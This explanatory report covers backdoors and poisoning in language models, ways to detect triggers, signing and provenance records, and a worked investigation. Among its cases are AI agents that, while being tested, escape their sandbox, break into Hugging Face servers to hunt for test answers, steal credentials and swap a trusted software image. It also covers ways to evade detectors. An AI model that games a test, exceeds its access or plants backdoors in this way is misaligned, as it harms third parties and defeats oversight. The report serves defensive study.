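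OpenAI (2026) traced the intrusion to AI agents running on its own models, which it was testing on hacking tasks with some safeguards turned off. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of the test answers. Part of the attack used malicious datasets to exploit flaws in the servers that processed them. This was not data poisoning, because no model trained on the datasets.

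According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and went from a single server to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They also changed a private source-code repository and proposed adding the change to the main version, but nobody accepted or released it. In another case, they used a public dataset repository to store private data they had taken. OpenAI's account of the intrusion describes no change to a hosted model.

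The companies' statements therefore indicate that the agents left hosted models alone, but this is weaker evidence than a check of every model file. Hugging Face published its statement on 16 July, while it was still assessing the damage and before anyone had linked the attack to OpenAI. The agents had also found credentials for 14 users' accounts with permission to write to the platform, so they may have been able to alter those users' repositories. They had little reason to do so, since they were trying to get the answers to a test.

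The incident is relevant to a fourth kind of attacker in Banerjee and Aarne's analysis, an AI agent that interferes with other AI systems for its own ends. They thought current models probably could not tamper with a successor's training, and the July agents did not try to. But one agent replaced a trusted software image in OpenAI's internal package store with its own version so that a test machine would run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. The image was ordinary software, but the method resembles replacing a trusted model file.

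The use of agents also makes RAND's levels harder to apply, because they rate an operation by the number of people and months it takes. If agents can do much of the work, a criminal or a lone researcher may be able to attempt an operation that once needed a large team. However, ARTEX leaked its own keys, which suggests that such help is not always reliable.

### Would a capable attacker combine stages?

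Banerjee and Aarne open with an imagined attack, set in 2028, that makes a good case for combining stages. Chinese intelligence officers steal the passwords of engineers at an AI company and study its data filters. They then fill public code repositories with poisoned data designed to pass those filters. The resulting coding model writes subtly insecure programs only when it recognises American software. In one variation, the trigger is a secret phrase that agents inside the target companies add to their employers' files. In another, the backdoor needs two triggers at once, such as an American codebase and a particular company's name, so the developer's tests are unlikely to activate it.

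Each step in this plan helps a later one succeed. Knowing the filters makes the poisoning more likely to work, and the secret phrase limits the damage to chosen victims. An attacker who fears exposure has good reason to make the extra effort to be that precise. Planting poisoned data in public repositories is also easier to deny than a break-in, because almost anyone could have put it there.

Yet an attacker with that much access may find it simpler to replace the finished weights with a version trained separately, an option Banerjee and Aarne also discuss. If the attacker could do this undetected, there would be no need to poison public data and wait for the next training run. Combining stages makes most sense for an attacker who has learned something about the developer but can't change its models directly, or who expects the developer to check the weights against earlier copies.

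The argument against long chains is strongest for outsiders who poison the web. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray", because the attacker has no control over the text after posting it. A state or a network the size of Pravda could publish enough text that some would get past even a strict filter, but that still might not teach a leading model a complicated behavior. The attacker would also have to wait for the model's release to find out whether the poisoning had worked.

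Criminals have little reason to accept that delay. The mining campaign needed only a false name and permission to run code, and Mir2k waited at most four days between uploading a file and arming it. Mir2k also shows that attackers will add a step when doing so is easy. Mir2k controlled both the hidden program and the template, so the second step did not depend on a filter, developer or training run. Chains of this kind are therefore more likely in the near future than those that begin in pretraining data, at least from attackers who want money.

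The balance is harder to judge for states. They can tolerate repeated failures over many training runs, and a single success could affect many organisations. But they have easier ways to break into most companies. A state would have the strongest reason to compromise a model in advance if its target were hard to reach by other means and about to give a model considerable authority.

### No public case joins all three stages

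The table classifies the main cases by stage. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is still the clearest public example of inputs becoming harmful training data.

| Case | Poisoned training data | Altered or fake model files | Manipulated input | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Yes | No | Yes, from users | Good: the bot's behaviour was public |
| Planted text and DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Unproven | No | Yes | Weak on how it worked |
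| Pravda network | Unproven | No | Yes, through search | Good for search, disputed on scale |
| Fake OpenAI repository, May 2026 | No | Yes | No | Good on the malware, weak on the number of victims |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | No | None found | No | Good: both companies gave accounts |
| Mining campaign, autumn 2026 | No | Yes | No | Good: payments and mining activity |
| Mir2k, November 2026 | No | Yes, in two steps | No | Moderate: one detailed analysis |
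| timdedid, November 2026 | No | Yes | Ordinary questions set it off | Moderate: one analysis and a matching file |
| Credential-stealing models, November 2026 | No | Yes | No | Good on the method, with no known victim |

No publicly documented attack has combined poisoned training data, an altered model file and an input designed to exploit them. The closest cases combine two of these elements. Tay connected inputs to training, and the timdedid models connected an altered file to words that users would type anyway. The DeepSeek case would also combine two if the planted text worked through training.

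The lack of a known case is some evidence that such attacks are uncommon, but it is weaker evidence because investigators are better at finding some stages than others. Most of the 2026 cases were discovered when someone found malicious code, a suspicious template or unusual activity on a server. A poisoned dataset would produce none of these signs. An attacker could have published one years ago, and its backdoor might not have been triggered yet.

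## Testing a finished model for hidden behaviour

Once Quillbrook has fine-tuned and quantized its model, it has one more chance to find a backdoor before the agent starts paying deposits. It has to examine the version it will actually run, because data screening can miss poisoned examples and some backdoors become active only after the download. Tests differ in what the tester must already have and in what results the methods produce.

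| Method | What the tester needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | The running model and a set of tasks | Any bad behaviour those tasks happen to set off |
| Automated questioning | The running model and other models to question and judge it | Conversations, and an opinion on whether something is wrong |
| Trigger reconstruction | The weights, and enough computing power to run the model many times | Candidate triggers that a person can try |
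| Reading internal activations | The weights, normal inputs and often some triggered ones | A warning about a particular input |
| Weight comparison | The weights and a trusted related version | Unusual changes, and sometimes part of the trigger |

### Ordinary tests and direct questions

Ordinary tests reveal a backdoor only if they include its trigger. If the trigger is a situation that arises in one of every 500 bookings (an invented figure), an agent run on 1,000 recorded bookings has about an 86% chance of meeting it at least once. A secret phrase is far harder to find. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, and a company testing 1,000 a second would need about 4,000 years to try them all.

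Testers can also look for odd patterns in an agent's work, such as too many file reads or unusually long steps. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, trained detectors on 1,198 recordings from six models, half of them showing an attack. The detectors were right 92.7% of the time on the model they were trained on, but only 49.2% of the time on other models, no better than chance. The timing of steps varied widely between models. Training on recordings from all six models, with the model's identity as an input, raised accuracy to 90.6%. Sanna imitated backdoors with examples in the prompt and rigged tools rather than training them into the weights. The study is therefore better evidence that such detectors transfer poorly between models than that they would catch a trained backdoor.

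Another approach is to question the model about itself. Draganov and colleagues tried this on models poisoned by Phantom Transfer. Some of these models always favoured Ronald Reagan, while others favoured Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. In direct questioning, the team asked each model about its favourite thing and its loyalties. In a prefill audit, they wrote the first words of the model's answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let it finish. A judge model then checked for signs of anything abnormal, and the table shows how often it found them.

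| Model | Direct questions, constant preference | Direct questions, triggered preference | Prefill, constant preference | Prefill, triggered preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% | Not available | Not available |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% | Not available | Not available |
| Gemma 3 | 100% | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| OLMo 2 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Clean Gemma 3 | 30% | 10% | 40% | 40% |

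Direct questions worked well on the constant preference, apart from the false alarms on the clean model. They suited it because a question about favourite things is close to what the attacker had planted. When the preference depended on a trigger, only Gemma 3 still stood out, and even there the judge never identified a backdoor from the direct questions or mentioned Reagan or Catholicism in its explanations. The only control was a clean Gemma 3, so the results for the other three models may partly reflect differences between model families.

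Draganov and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which one model questions the suspect model over several turns and another scores the conversation. Under Petri's standard instructions, the poisoned models scored between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for how much they needed attention, with and without a trigger, while the clean model scored 6.4. Instructions to look specifically for favouritism or backdoors did not reliably separate poisoned from clean models either.

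### Reconstructing the trigger

Testers may be able to recover the trigger from a poisoned model, because language models memorise parts of their training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft around this idea. The scanner needs the model's files but no trusted earlier version.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and generates continuations with 510 different settings. Poisoned models often produce whole poisoned examples in response, including the trigger. The scanner finds strings that recur in these outputs and cuts them into short candidate phrases. It then puts each candidate x in front of a few harmless questions and calculates

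score(x) = average of [γ × A(x) + δ × H(x) + ζ × B(x)]

Here A measures attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate, H measures how unpredictable the model's answer is, and B measures how probable its usual answer remains. The constants γ, δ and ζ set their relative weights. A real trigger tends to lower A, H and B because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, gives a more predictable answer and becomes less likely to give its usual one. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and flags the model if any of them changes the model's answers enough.

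The scanner caught 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a hostile sentence and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the cases it missed, the trigger either did not stand out in the leaked text or did not reach the top ten.

An approximate trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase that did not resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

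They also say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but this is less true of its last step. To decide whether answers had changed enough, they measured repeated text when the planted behaviour was the hostile sentence, and used a program that finds security flaws when it was insecure code. Quillbrook would need its own measure for payments to the wrong account.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for a scanner that could check large numbers of models. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the scanner is ready for a model hub, because a scanner with a false positive rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

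The method is also designed mainly for fixed phrases. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) points to research on triggers made of several strings scattered through a conversation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional series. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This check used one sampling setting, while Microsoft's scanner uses 510, so it isn't a full test of the scanner. Still, a trigger defined by tone or topic may well leak less than a fixed phrase.

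Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as a prompt that indicates a certain year. They assumed that the tester already knew the bad action, and searched the model's internal signals for the situation that leads to it. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger.

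### Reading internal activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input. If a backdoor changes them consistently, a simple classifier called a linear probe can learn to recognise the change. The probe can then flag an input that contains the trigger, possibly before the agent acts, but it doesn't reveal the trigger in advance.

In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) tested probes on backdoored language models. TrojAI was a programme to detect and remove backdoors, run from 2020 by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The team measured each probe by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random triggered input a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

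The median AUC was 0.993. The average was 0.998 for backdoors whose planted response came straight after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later. These figures use the best layer in each model, which slightly overstates the method's performance. However, probe performance on most models levelled off after about the fourth layer, so a defender would not have to search hard for a good layer.

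These probes were trained on examples of the backdoor at work, which Quillbrook doesn't have, but such examples may not be necessary. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes with an AUC above 0.99 on "sleeper agent" models like Hubinger's, including some trained on generic pairs of examples unrelated to the trigger. It cautions that the same signal might not appear in another model family or in a backdoor trained to avoid a known probe.

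A method can also recognise a trigger without being able to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It broke the models' activations into simpler components and found some that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Some of these components did not control the switch, but suppressing certain others stopped it.

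### Comparing weights with a trusted version

A tester who has a trusted version of a model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's to isolate what changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) describes a method that can identify part of a trigger from this difference without running the suspect model. Khilar planted backdoors in small models that answered questions about capital cities. When the trigger was present, the models agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested.

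For each token k in the vocabulary, Khilar's method measures how strongly the weight changes act on that token:

σ(k) = ‖ΔW × x(k)‖

ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and the reference model's at one place in the network, and x(k) is what that place receives when the token is k. This score is almost useless alone, because all fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each score with what is normal for that token:

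z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the average and spread of the token's score among clean fine-tuned models. The method takes each token's highest z across several early layers and returns the top token, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

Khilar committed to a written procedure before testing it on new triggers. In all 14 ordinary runs, on two types of model, the procedure ranked one of the trigger's tokens first. For one of those models, it chose from 49,152 tokens.

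The method did less well against attackers who prepared for it. When they kept the backdoor out of some of the early layers, it found 12 of 14 triggers, and when they also disguised this with clean training, it found 10 of 12. Two attacks defeated it completely. One put the backdoor beyond the layers the method examines, and it found none of 16 triggers. The other trained the model to keep the trigger's score low without weakening the backdoor. Even then, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place in each of the eight models tested. A method that returned ten candidates instead of one would have found it, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms that would cause.

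The main obstacle for most companies is getting the trusted models the method requires. The tester needs the exact base model the suspect was fine-tuned from, at least five clean models fine-tuned from the same base, and a separate reference model for the subtraction. The clean models can come from unrelated tasks. Quillbrook could use the original developer's release as the base, but it might have to fine-tune six clean models itself, each with 30 billion weights. The base also has to be clean. If someone had poisoned the original developer's pretraining data, the backdoor would be in all these models and would largely disappear in the subtraction.

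Khilar's main tests used models with at most 0.5 billion parameters, a sixtieth the size of Quillbrook's model. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models with reference sets, but was much less effective on large, complex ones. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

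Finding the trigger this way doesn't remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still worked 97% of the time. The method also identified the trigger in a model whose backdoor no longer worked, so a tester should always try the phrase before concluding that a backdoor works.

Tanveer's scanner combines weight differences with other signals. It labelled every clean model "suspicious", but it gave its stronger label, "backdoored", to four of the five altered models and none of the clean ones. However, Tanveer developed the scanner using these same models, so it might do worse on new ones.

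### How the wrong calibration data ruined a detector

Watch the Weights, a method that Zhong and Raghunathan published in 2025, subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and extracts the main directions of change. It then runs the model on clean calibration data, records how strongly the activations normally line up with those directions, and flags any later task whose activations fall outside that range. According to Khilar, Zhong and Raghunathan reported catching 56% to 100% of backdoor prompts with false positive rates of at most 1%.

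Boisvert and colleagues tried it on the backdoored agents they had fine-tuned on clean data. It flagged every attack, but also 97% of harmless tasks in the tool-use test. In the web-browsing test it flagged 100% of harmless tasks, so it did not distinguish them from attacks at all.

The calibration data explains much of this. For the tool-use agent, the team drew 1,000 examples from the clean fine-tuning data, mostly general tool calls from the Glaive dataset. Even the smallest version of that data had only 70 airline examples among 1,000. The test tasks were all about airlines, so the detector learned Glaive's style as normal and flagged ordinary airline work as suspicious.

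The browsing result is more troubling because the calibration data looked like a reasonable match. The 10,000 recordings came from the same set of test websites, but from a different collection project. Boisvert and colleagues attribute these false alarms to a mismatch as well. Matching the websites was evidently not enough, and the way the recordings were made may also have mattered.

A better match might make the method work, but the researchers did not test one. They also don't report whether attacks scored further outside the normal range than harmless tasks did. If attacks did, a higher threshold could have separated them from harmless tasks.

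Quillbrook's best calibration data would be its own agent's bookings, checked by hand. Without that check, the detector would learn to treat the backdoor as normal if the trigger had already appeared in some of those jobs.

### Weak backdoors and accidental ones

Reese and colleagues judge that working backwards to the trigger was arguably the most successful approach across TrojAI's competitions, especially as models grew. But it required far more computing power than weight analysis. They consider the traditional methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea. Microsoft's scanner avoids part of this problem by searching only text that the model has leaked.

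Most detectors are developed on backdoors that work nearly every time, so TrojAI's evaluators also ran existing detectors on models with less reliable ones. For models that answered questions about a text, the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05. For large language models, the four best detectors had all scored a perfect 1.0 on the original test, but their results varied widely on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing. The sample is small, but it shows that a detector's perfect score on strong backdoors does little to predict how well it will detect weak ones.

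The programme also found "natural trojans", harmful shortcuts that a model learns without an attacker. For example, a classifier might rely too heavily on grass in the background to recognise cows. An attacker could exploit such a weakness in the same way as a planted backdoor. If a scanner finds a phrase that makes Quillbrook's agent misbehave, the company should fix the problem, but it can't assume that somebody planted it.

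### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. Their first result uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. An attacker can add a check to any model so that it misbehaves only when the input carries a valid signature. Someone who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to trigger the bad behaviour.

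Researchers have also shown that, in certain simple networks built on random features, a backdoor can remain hidden from someone who has the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses.

Both proofs assume that no tester can solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time, and that the attacker trains the model or constructs its weights. Khilar cites later work that extends the idea to pretrained image models and, for one class of deep networks, hides the backdoor even from a tester with unlimited computing power.

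The proofs show that an attacker can build an undetectable backdoor, but some backdoors can be detected. The backdoors in Microsoft's and Khilar's experiments came from ordinary training on poisoned examples and left traces that a tester could find. Khilar cites a possible general explanation from Kaneko, who argues that a model can acquire a trigger through poisoned data only if it can learn to recognise that trigger from examples. A secure signature check is hard to learn this way, so if Kaneko is right, attackers who can only contribute training data cannot use the kind of backdoor in the proofs. A trigger that is easy enough to learn should, on the same argument, also be possible to reconstruct from the weights.

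The repackager who supplied Quillbrook's model could edit the weights directly, so this argument would not rule out a hidden signature check. But Quillbrook can also get the original developer's release and compare the weights, which would reveal any that the repackager changed. The proofs concern a tester who has no clean copy to compare against.

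## Records that link data, training runs and model files

Quillbrook can compare the repackager's weights with the original developer's only if it knows that its copy of the original is genuine. Provenance records can establish this through cryptographic hashes and digital signatures, which software developers have used for decades.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, called a hash. The most common function, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight in a 60-gigabyte model gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given file.

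Anyone who has the right hash can check a download, but it is hard to know that the hash is right, because an attacker who takes over a hub page can replace both the file and the hash beside it. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing is for the bad days* that a stored hash shows only that the bytes haven't changed since someone stored the hash, not that they were correct in the first place.

A digital signature connects the hash to whoever vouches for it. The publisher keeps one key private and gives a matching public key to everyone. It signs the file by computing

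signature = Sign(private key, hash of the file)

and a user checks the result by computing

Verify(public key, hash of the file, signature) = valid or invalid

Nobody can practically produce a valid signature without the private key. But the user also has to know who owns the public key used to check it. The person behind the Mir2k account could have signed both malicious models with their own key, and the signatures would have been valid.

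Publishers can lose their private keys or have them stolen. Sigstore, a widely used signing system, avoids long-lived keys by confirming the signer's identity, such as an email account, and issuing a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. A record of the signing time, such as an entry in a public log, then shows that the signature was made within those ten minutes. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published on 3 December 2026, describes a flaw that let anyone with a single stolen login token forge Sigstore signatures indefinitely. The maintainers had fixed it on 22 November, the day Chainguard reported it.

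The cryptography used to sign records can also weaken. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms. The newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected. People may use a model for years after its release, so publishers would be wise to plan to re-sign their records under those standards.

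### Linking the records

A signature on one file covers only one moment in a model's history, so covering the whole history requires a signed record of each step's inputs and outputs. The table shows the records Quillbrook could keep when it trains its next version, with each hash shortened to four characters.

| Record | Contents | Alteration it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset snapshot | The training examples have hash 7a1c | Someone edits a recording after the snapshot |
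| Training run | 7a1c and base model 5d02 went in, and e93b came out | Someone trains on a different dataset or base model |
| Checkpoint (the saved weights) | The file in storage has hash e93b | An insider changes a few neurons in the stored file |
| Conversion | e93b went in, and 20f6 came out | Someone quantizes a different checkpoint |
| Deployed copy | The file on the server has hash 20f6 | Someone replaces the file after conversion |

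If an insider edits the checkpoint just before quantization, the conversion record will begin with a hash, such as b418, that does not match the e93b in the training record. The quantization itself would run normally, so only comparing the two records reveals the edit.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends listing each data source with its version, origin, hash and token count, along with everything the developer did to the raw data. It also recommends protecting the record of how much each source contributes to the training mix. For the training run, *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) adds the code, software versions, settings, random seeds and type of chip. A developer can publish only the hashes of sensitive entries and reveal the entries later to an auditor.

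*Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes putting a hash of the training dataset in a public log that nobody can edit, before training begins. A developer who later discovered poisoned data could not secretly substitute a cleaner dataset in the records.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that a file has not changed since it was signed, but not whether the training data was poisoned.

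If one of Quillbrook's recordings was poisoned before the snapshot, every hash in the table would still match. The records would also match if a malicious runtime library, like the one Rahaman and colleagues built, altered the examples in memory during training, because the dataset file would be unchanged and the checkpoint would be the one that training produced. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that integrity checks alone can't rule out a backdoor.

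A signed record can also be false. Whoever runs the conversion could quantize e93b correctly, discard the result and record a backdoored file as the output. The signature would show which account signed the record, which may deter an employee but not someone using an anonymous account.

*Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, which publishes image-recognition software. The attackers compromised the project's release process, so the first malicious versions came with valid signed records of their origin. They then used a stolen access token to upload later versions, which had no such records. The missing records helped investigators tell the two batches apart, but checking signatures would not have protected anyone from the first batch.

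### The tools and who uses them

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a common format for signing models. It lists the hash of every file in a bundle and puts one signature on the whole list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The bundle can include weights, settings, tokenizers and datasets. If a file is changed, added or removed, the bundle no longer matches the signed list.

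SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades the evidence about how a piece of software was built. At level 1, a record of the build exists. At level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs the record, so the developer can't simply write it by hand. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and prevents them from accessing its signing keys.

SLSA build records usually use the in-toto format, which can also describe steps other than builds. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes in-toto's purpose as letting users check that the expected steps produced the files they received. Tan and colleagues use in-toto statements for their training records.

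CycloneDX and SPDX are formats for inventories, which for an AI system can list its models, datasets, software and settings. If someone discovers that a public dataset is poisoned, a company with good inventories can quickly find which of its products used it. *Agentic process evidence* points out that an inventory records what a product contains, not the process that made it. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a tool that marks which entries someone declared, which the tool inferred and which it could not resolve. These labels help readers avoid mistaking a guess for a verified fact.

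These formats fit ordinary software better than models. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) attributes this partly to training that gives different results each time and to models derived from several parent models. Difficulties also arise outside AI. Nesbitt cites a study by Sivana Hamer and co-authors of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA, which identified complex implementation and unclear communication as the main obstacles to adoption.

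The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes three levels of maturity for model signing. A publisher first signs files, then links each model's signature to those of the models and data it depends on, and finally produces detailed statements that software can check against a company's rules. Most of the progress so far is at the first level. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has also worked with Google's model hub, Kaggle, on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload.

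Elsewhere, even unsigned records are uncommon. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the entries for 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset. Uploaders fill in these fields themselves, so the share with verifiable records must be smaller. There seems to be no comparable count of signed models across the hubs.

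### The gap when someone republishes a model

Most people who run a model on their own machine use a quantized file from a third party. Fogel and colleagues reported that, as of April 2026, Hugging Face hosted GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, and that people shared these files without signatures or records of how they were made. Even if the original developer signs its weights, the signature can't cover the quantized file, because quantization changes the weights.

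The third party could sign the quantized file, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest repackager can just as easily sign a backdoored one. To establish that the file came from the signed original, someone has to repeat the quantization and get exactly the same result.

Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026. By their criteria, none recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the quantization, partly because the GGUF format has no field for the compiler, processor type or arithmetic settings. The model pages could have included this information, but only 19 gave the version of the quantization program and none gave the other details. The full-precision weights and any calibration data were publicly available for about three-quarters of the repositories, by the more generous of two counting rules.

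They then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories. They matched one using only the published information. After working out two missing details, they matched seven bit for bit.

One detail was the precision of each part of the model. The file's label gave a general type, but the repackager had kept some parts at higher precision. For one small model, using the labels alone reproduced none of its 23 quantized versions, and adding these details reproduced all 23.

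The other detail was how the computer rounds. To calculate a × b + c, a processor can round after both the multiplication and the addition, or only once at the end, and the results sometimes differ in the last digit. Quantization compares many possible scales for each block of weights, and when two are nearly tied, that digit can change which one it picks. Two honest people with different processors can therefore get different files. In a direct comparison, one compiler setting removed the difference for all four formats, with almost no effect on the model's quality. As of September 2026, however, it was not the default in llama.cpp, the program that most of these repackagers use.

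Some repackagers also use calibration data to help the program identify which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai recomputed one model's calibration values from the same text and got numbers that differed from the originals by a few thousandths of a percent. These differences changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of data. The repackager therefore has to publish the exact calibration file, and the signed record has to include its hash.

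### Why a close match isn't enough

Untampered copies of a model can differ slightly, so a checker might accept small differences. Liu and Tsai tested how much tampering this would allow and found that, in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about two million small random edits could pass as ordinary variation between machines.

Carefully chosen edits are more dangerous. Liu and Tsai slightly changed the numbers for a single word and made the model answer that the opposite of hot is "hot". None of their three statistical tests detected the change. The same approach worked on a second prompt and failed on a third.

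Checking a random sample of the file doesn't solve the problem either. If an attacker altered 10 of a million blocks, a checker who recomputed 1% of the blocks would have about a 10% chance of finding an altered one. A sample is most likely to miss small edits like the attack by Zeng and colleagues, which changes fewer than ten neurons.

An exact match rules out tampering during the conversion but not before it. The backdoors that Dardini and colleagues activated through quantization would pass this check, because anyone who repeated the conversion honestly would get the same backdoor.

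### Signing templates and settings too

Liu and Tsai compared only the weights in each file, leaving out the section that holds the chat template because the quantization program also writes details of the user's folders there. A file with a malicious template could therefore pass their comparison. The signed record needs separate entries for the template, tokenizer and settings. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that common ways of documenting models and datasets leave out chat templates.

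Signing the settings file may not be enough. In the Transformers flaw that Pluto Security found, an entry in that file made the library fetch code from a second repository. A signature on the settings would cover that repository's address but not its code, which the attacker could change later. The record would also need the code's hash, or the user could refuse models that load anything from elsewhere.

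Templates are also unusually easy to check. The GGUF files on Hugging Face share so few distinct templates that a trusted group could review them all and publish a signed list of the hashes of those it considers safe. Companies that customise their templates would have to review their own.

Even more simply, Quillbrook can compare the hashes of the repackager's weight files with those of the original developer's files. They should match exactly if the repackager changed only the template. The comparison takes minutes and needs no scanner. If the hashes differ, Quillbrook can ask why or download the original.

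### Stronger evidence about training

Everything described so far relies on the developer's account of training. The most direct way to check that account is to train the model again from the stated data and compare the results. Reproducible training means setting up the process so that a second run gives identical weights. Software developers have shown that something similar can work at scale. Liu and Tsai report that, after a decade of effort, over 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux operating system, come out identical in repeated builds.

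Training is harder to repeat exactly because it involves vast numbers of additions on many chips at once. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding, and small differences grow as training continues. Repeating a run also takes as much computing as the original, so this check is more realistic for fine-tuning than for a leading model's pretraining. Quillbrook could train twice on separate machines, with the software set to add in a fixed order. If the weights matched, a malicious library on only one of the machines could not have altered them.

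In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a cheaper version called proof of training data. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and gives a checker the training data in the order it was used. The checker reruns a few stretches of training and tests whether each ends with weights close to the next saved copy. Rerunning 5% of a $100 million training run would cost about $5 million. Storage is an added cost, since 100 copies of the largest K2-Horizon model's weights would take up about 76 terabytes.

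This is still a research method, and it detects large deceptions better than small ones. If a developer's employee secretly added 250 poisoned documents, spread evenly over 100 stretches of training, each stretch would contain two or three, and their effect on the weights could easily be indistinguishable from ordinary rounding differences. The developer must also show the checker its data. A zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, would avoid that, but producing one takes far more computing than the training itself.

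In hardware attestation, a protected part of the processor measures which program is running and on which inputs, then signs the result with a key that the computer's owner can't extract. Training runs only once, so this should take much less computation than retraining. But the user has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the program still has to be safe, because a chip can correctly attest to a training run that used a malicious library.

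This approach is still at an early stage for AI models. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, that releases a model's weights only to approved serving software. The standard covers where a model runs but not how it was trained. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of measurements from real chips.

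When no records exist, researchers can look for evidence of a model's ancestry in the model itself. Cisco (2026) examined NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which started from Alibaba's Qwen, using one method that compares models' weights and another that compares their responses. Such methods could help expose a false claim about a base model. They can't replace a record of the training data, because two models with the same parent may since have been trained on very different data.

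## Auditing and investigating across the stages

A clue from one stage of an attack can show investigators what to look for at the others. Suppose a carrier tells Quillbrook six weeks after launch that it never received a £1,400 deposit, and bank records show the agent paid a different account. Nobody had noticed anything wrong with the training data, template or weights, but the engineers now have a specific bad action to explain.

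### From a bad payment to its cause

The engineers suspend unapproved payments and copy the logs, weights, template and the agent's saved notes, since a repair could destroy evidence. According to the log, the agent read nine web pages and two emails before paying. The model's output varies, so they replay the job 20 times with a fake payment tool, and the agent makes the false payment 17 times. They then remove as much of the agent's input as they can while still producing the payment, until only one short phrase from a page footer is left.

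The footer contains no instruction to pay anyone, so this doesn't look like an ordinary prompt injection. It doesn't contain the account number either, so the number must come from somewhere else in the system. The engineers treat the phrase as a candidate trigger and search for it and the account number in the fine-tuning examples, the chat template, the saved notes and any documents the agent retrieved. They find both in 120 of the 8,000 recordings, all from three websites. The two engineers who read 300 recordings before training had almost certainly seen the phrase without recognizing its significance.

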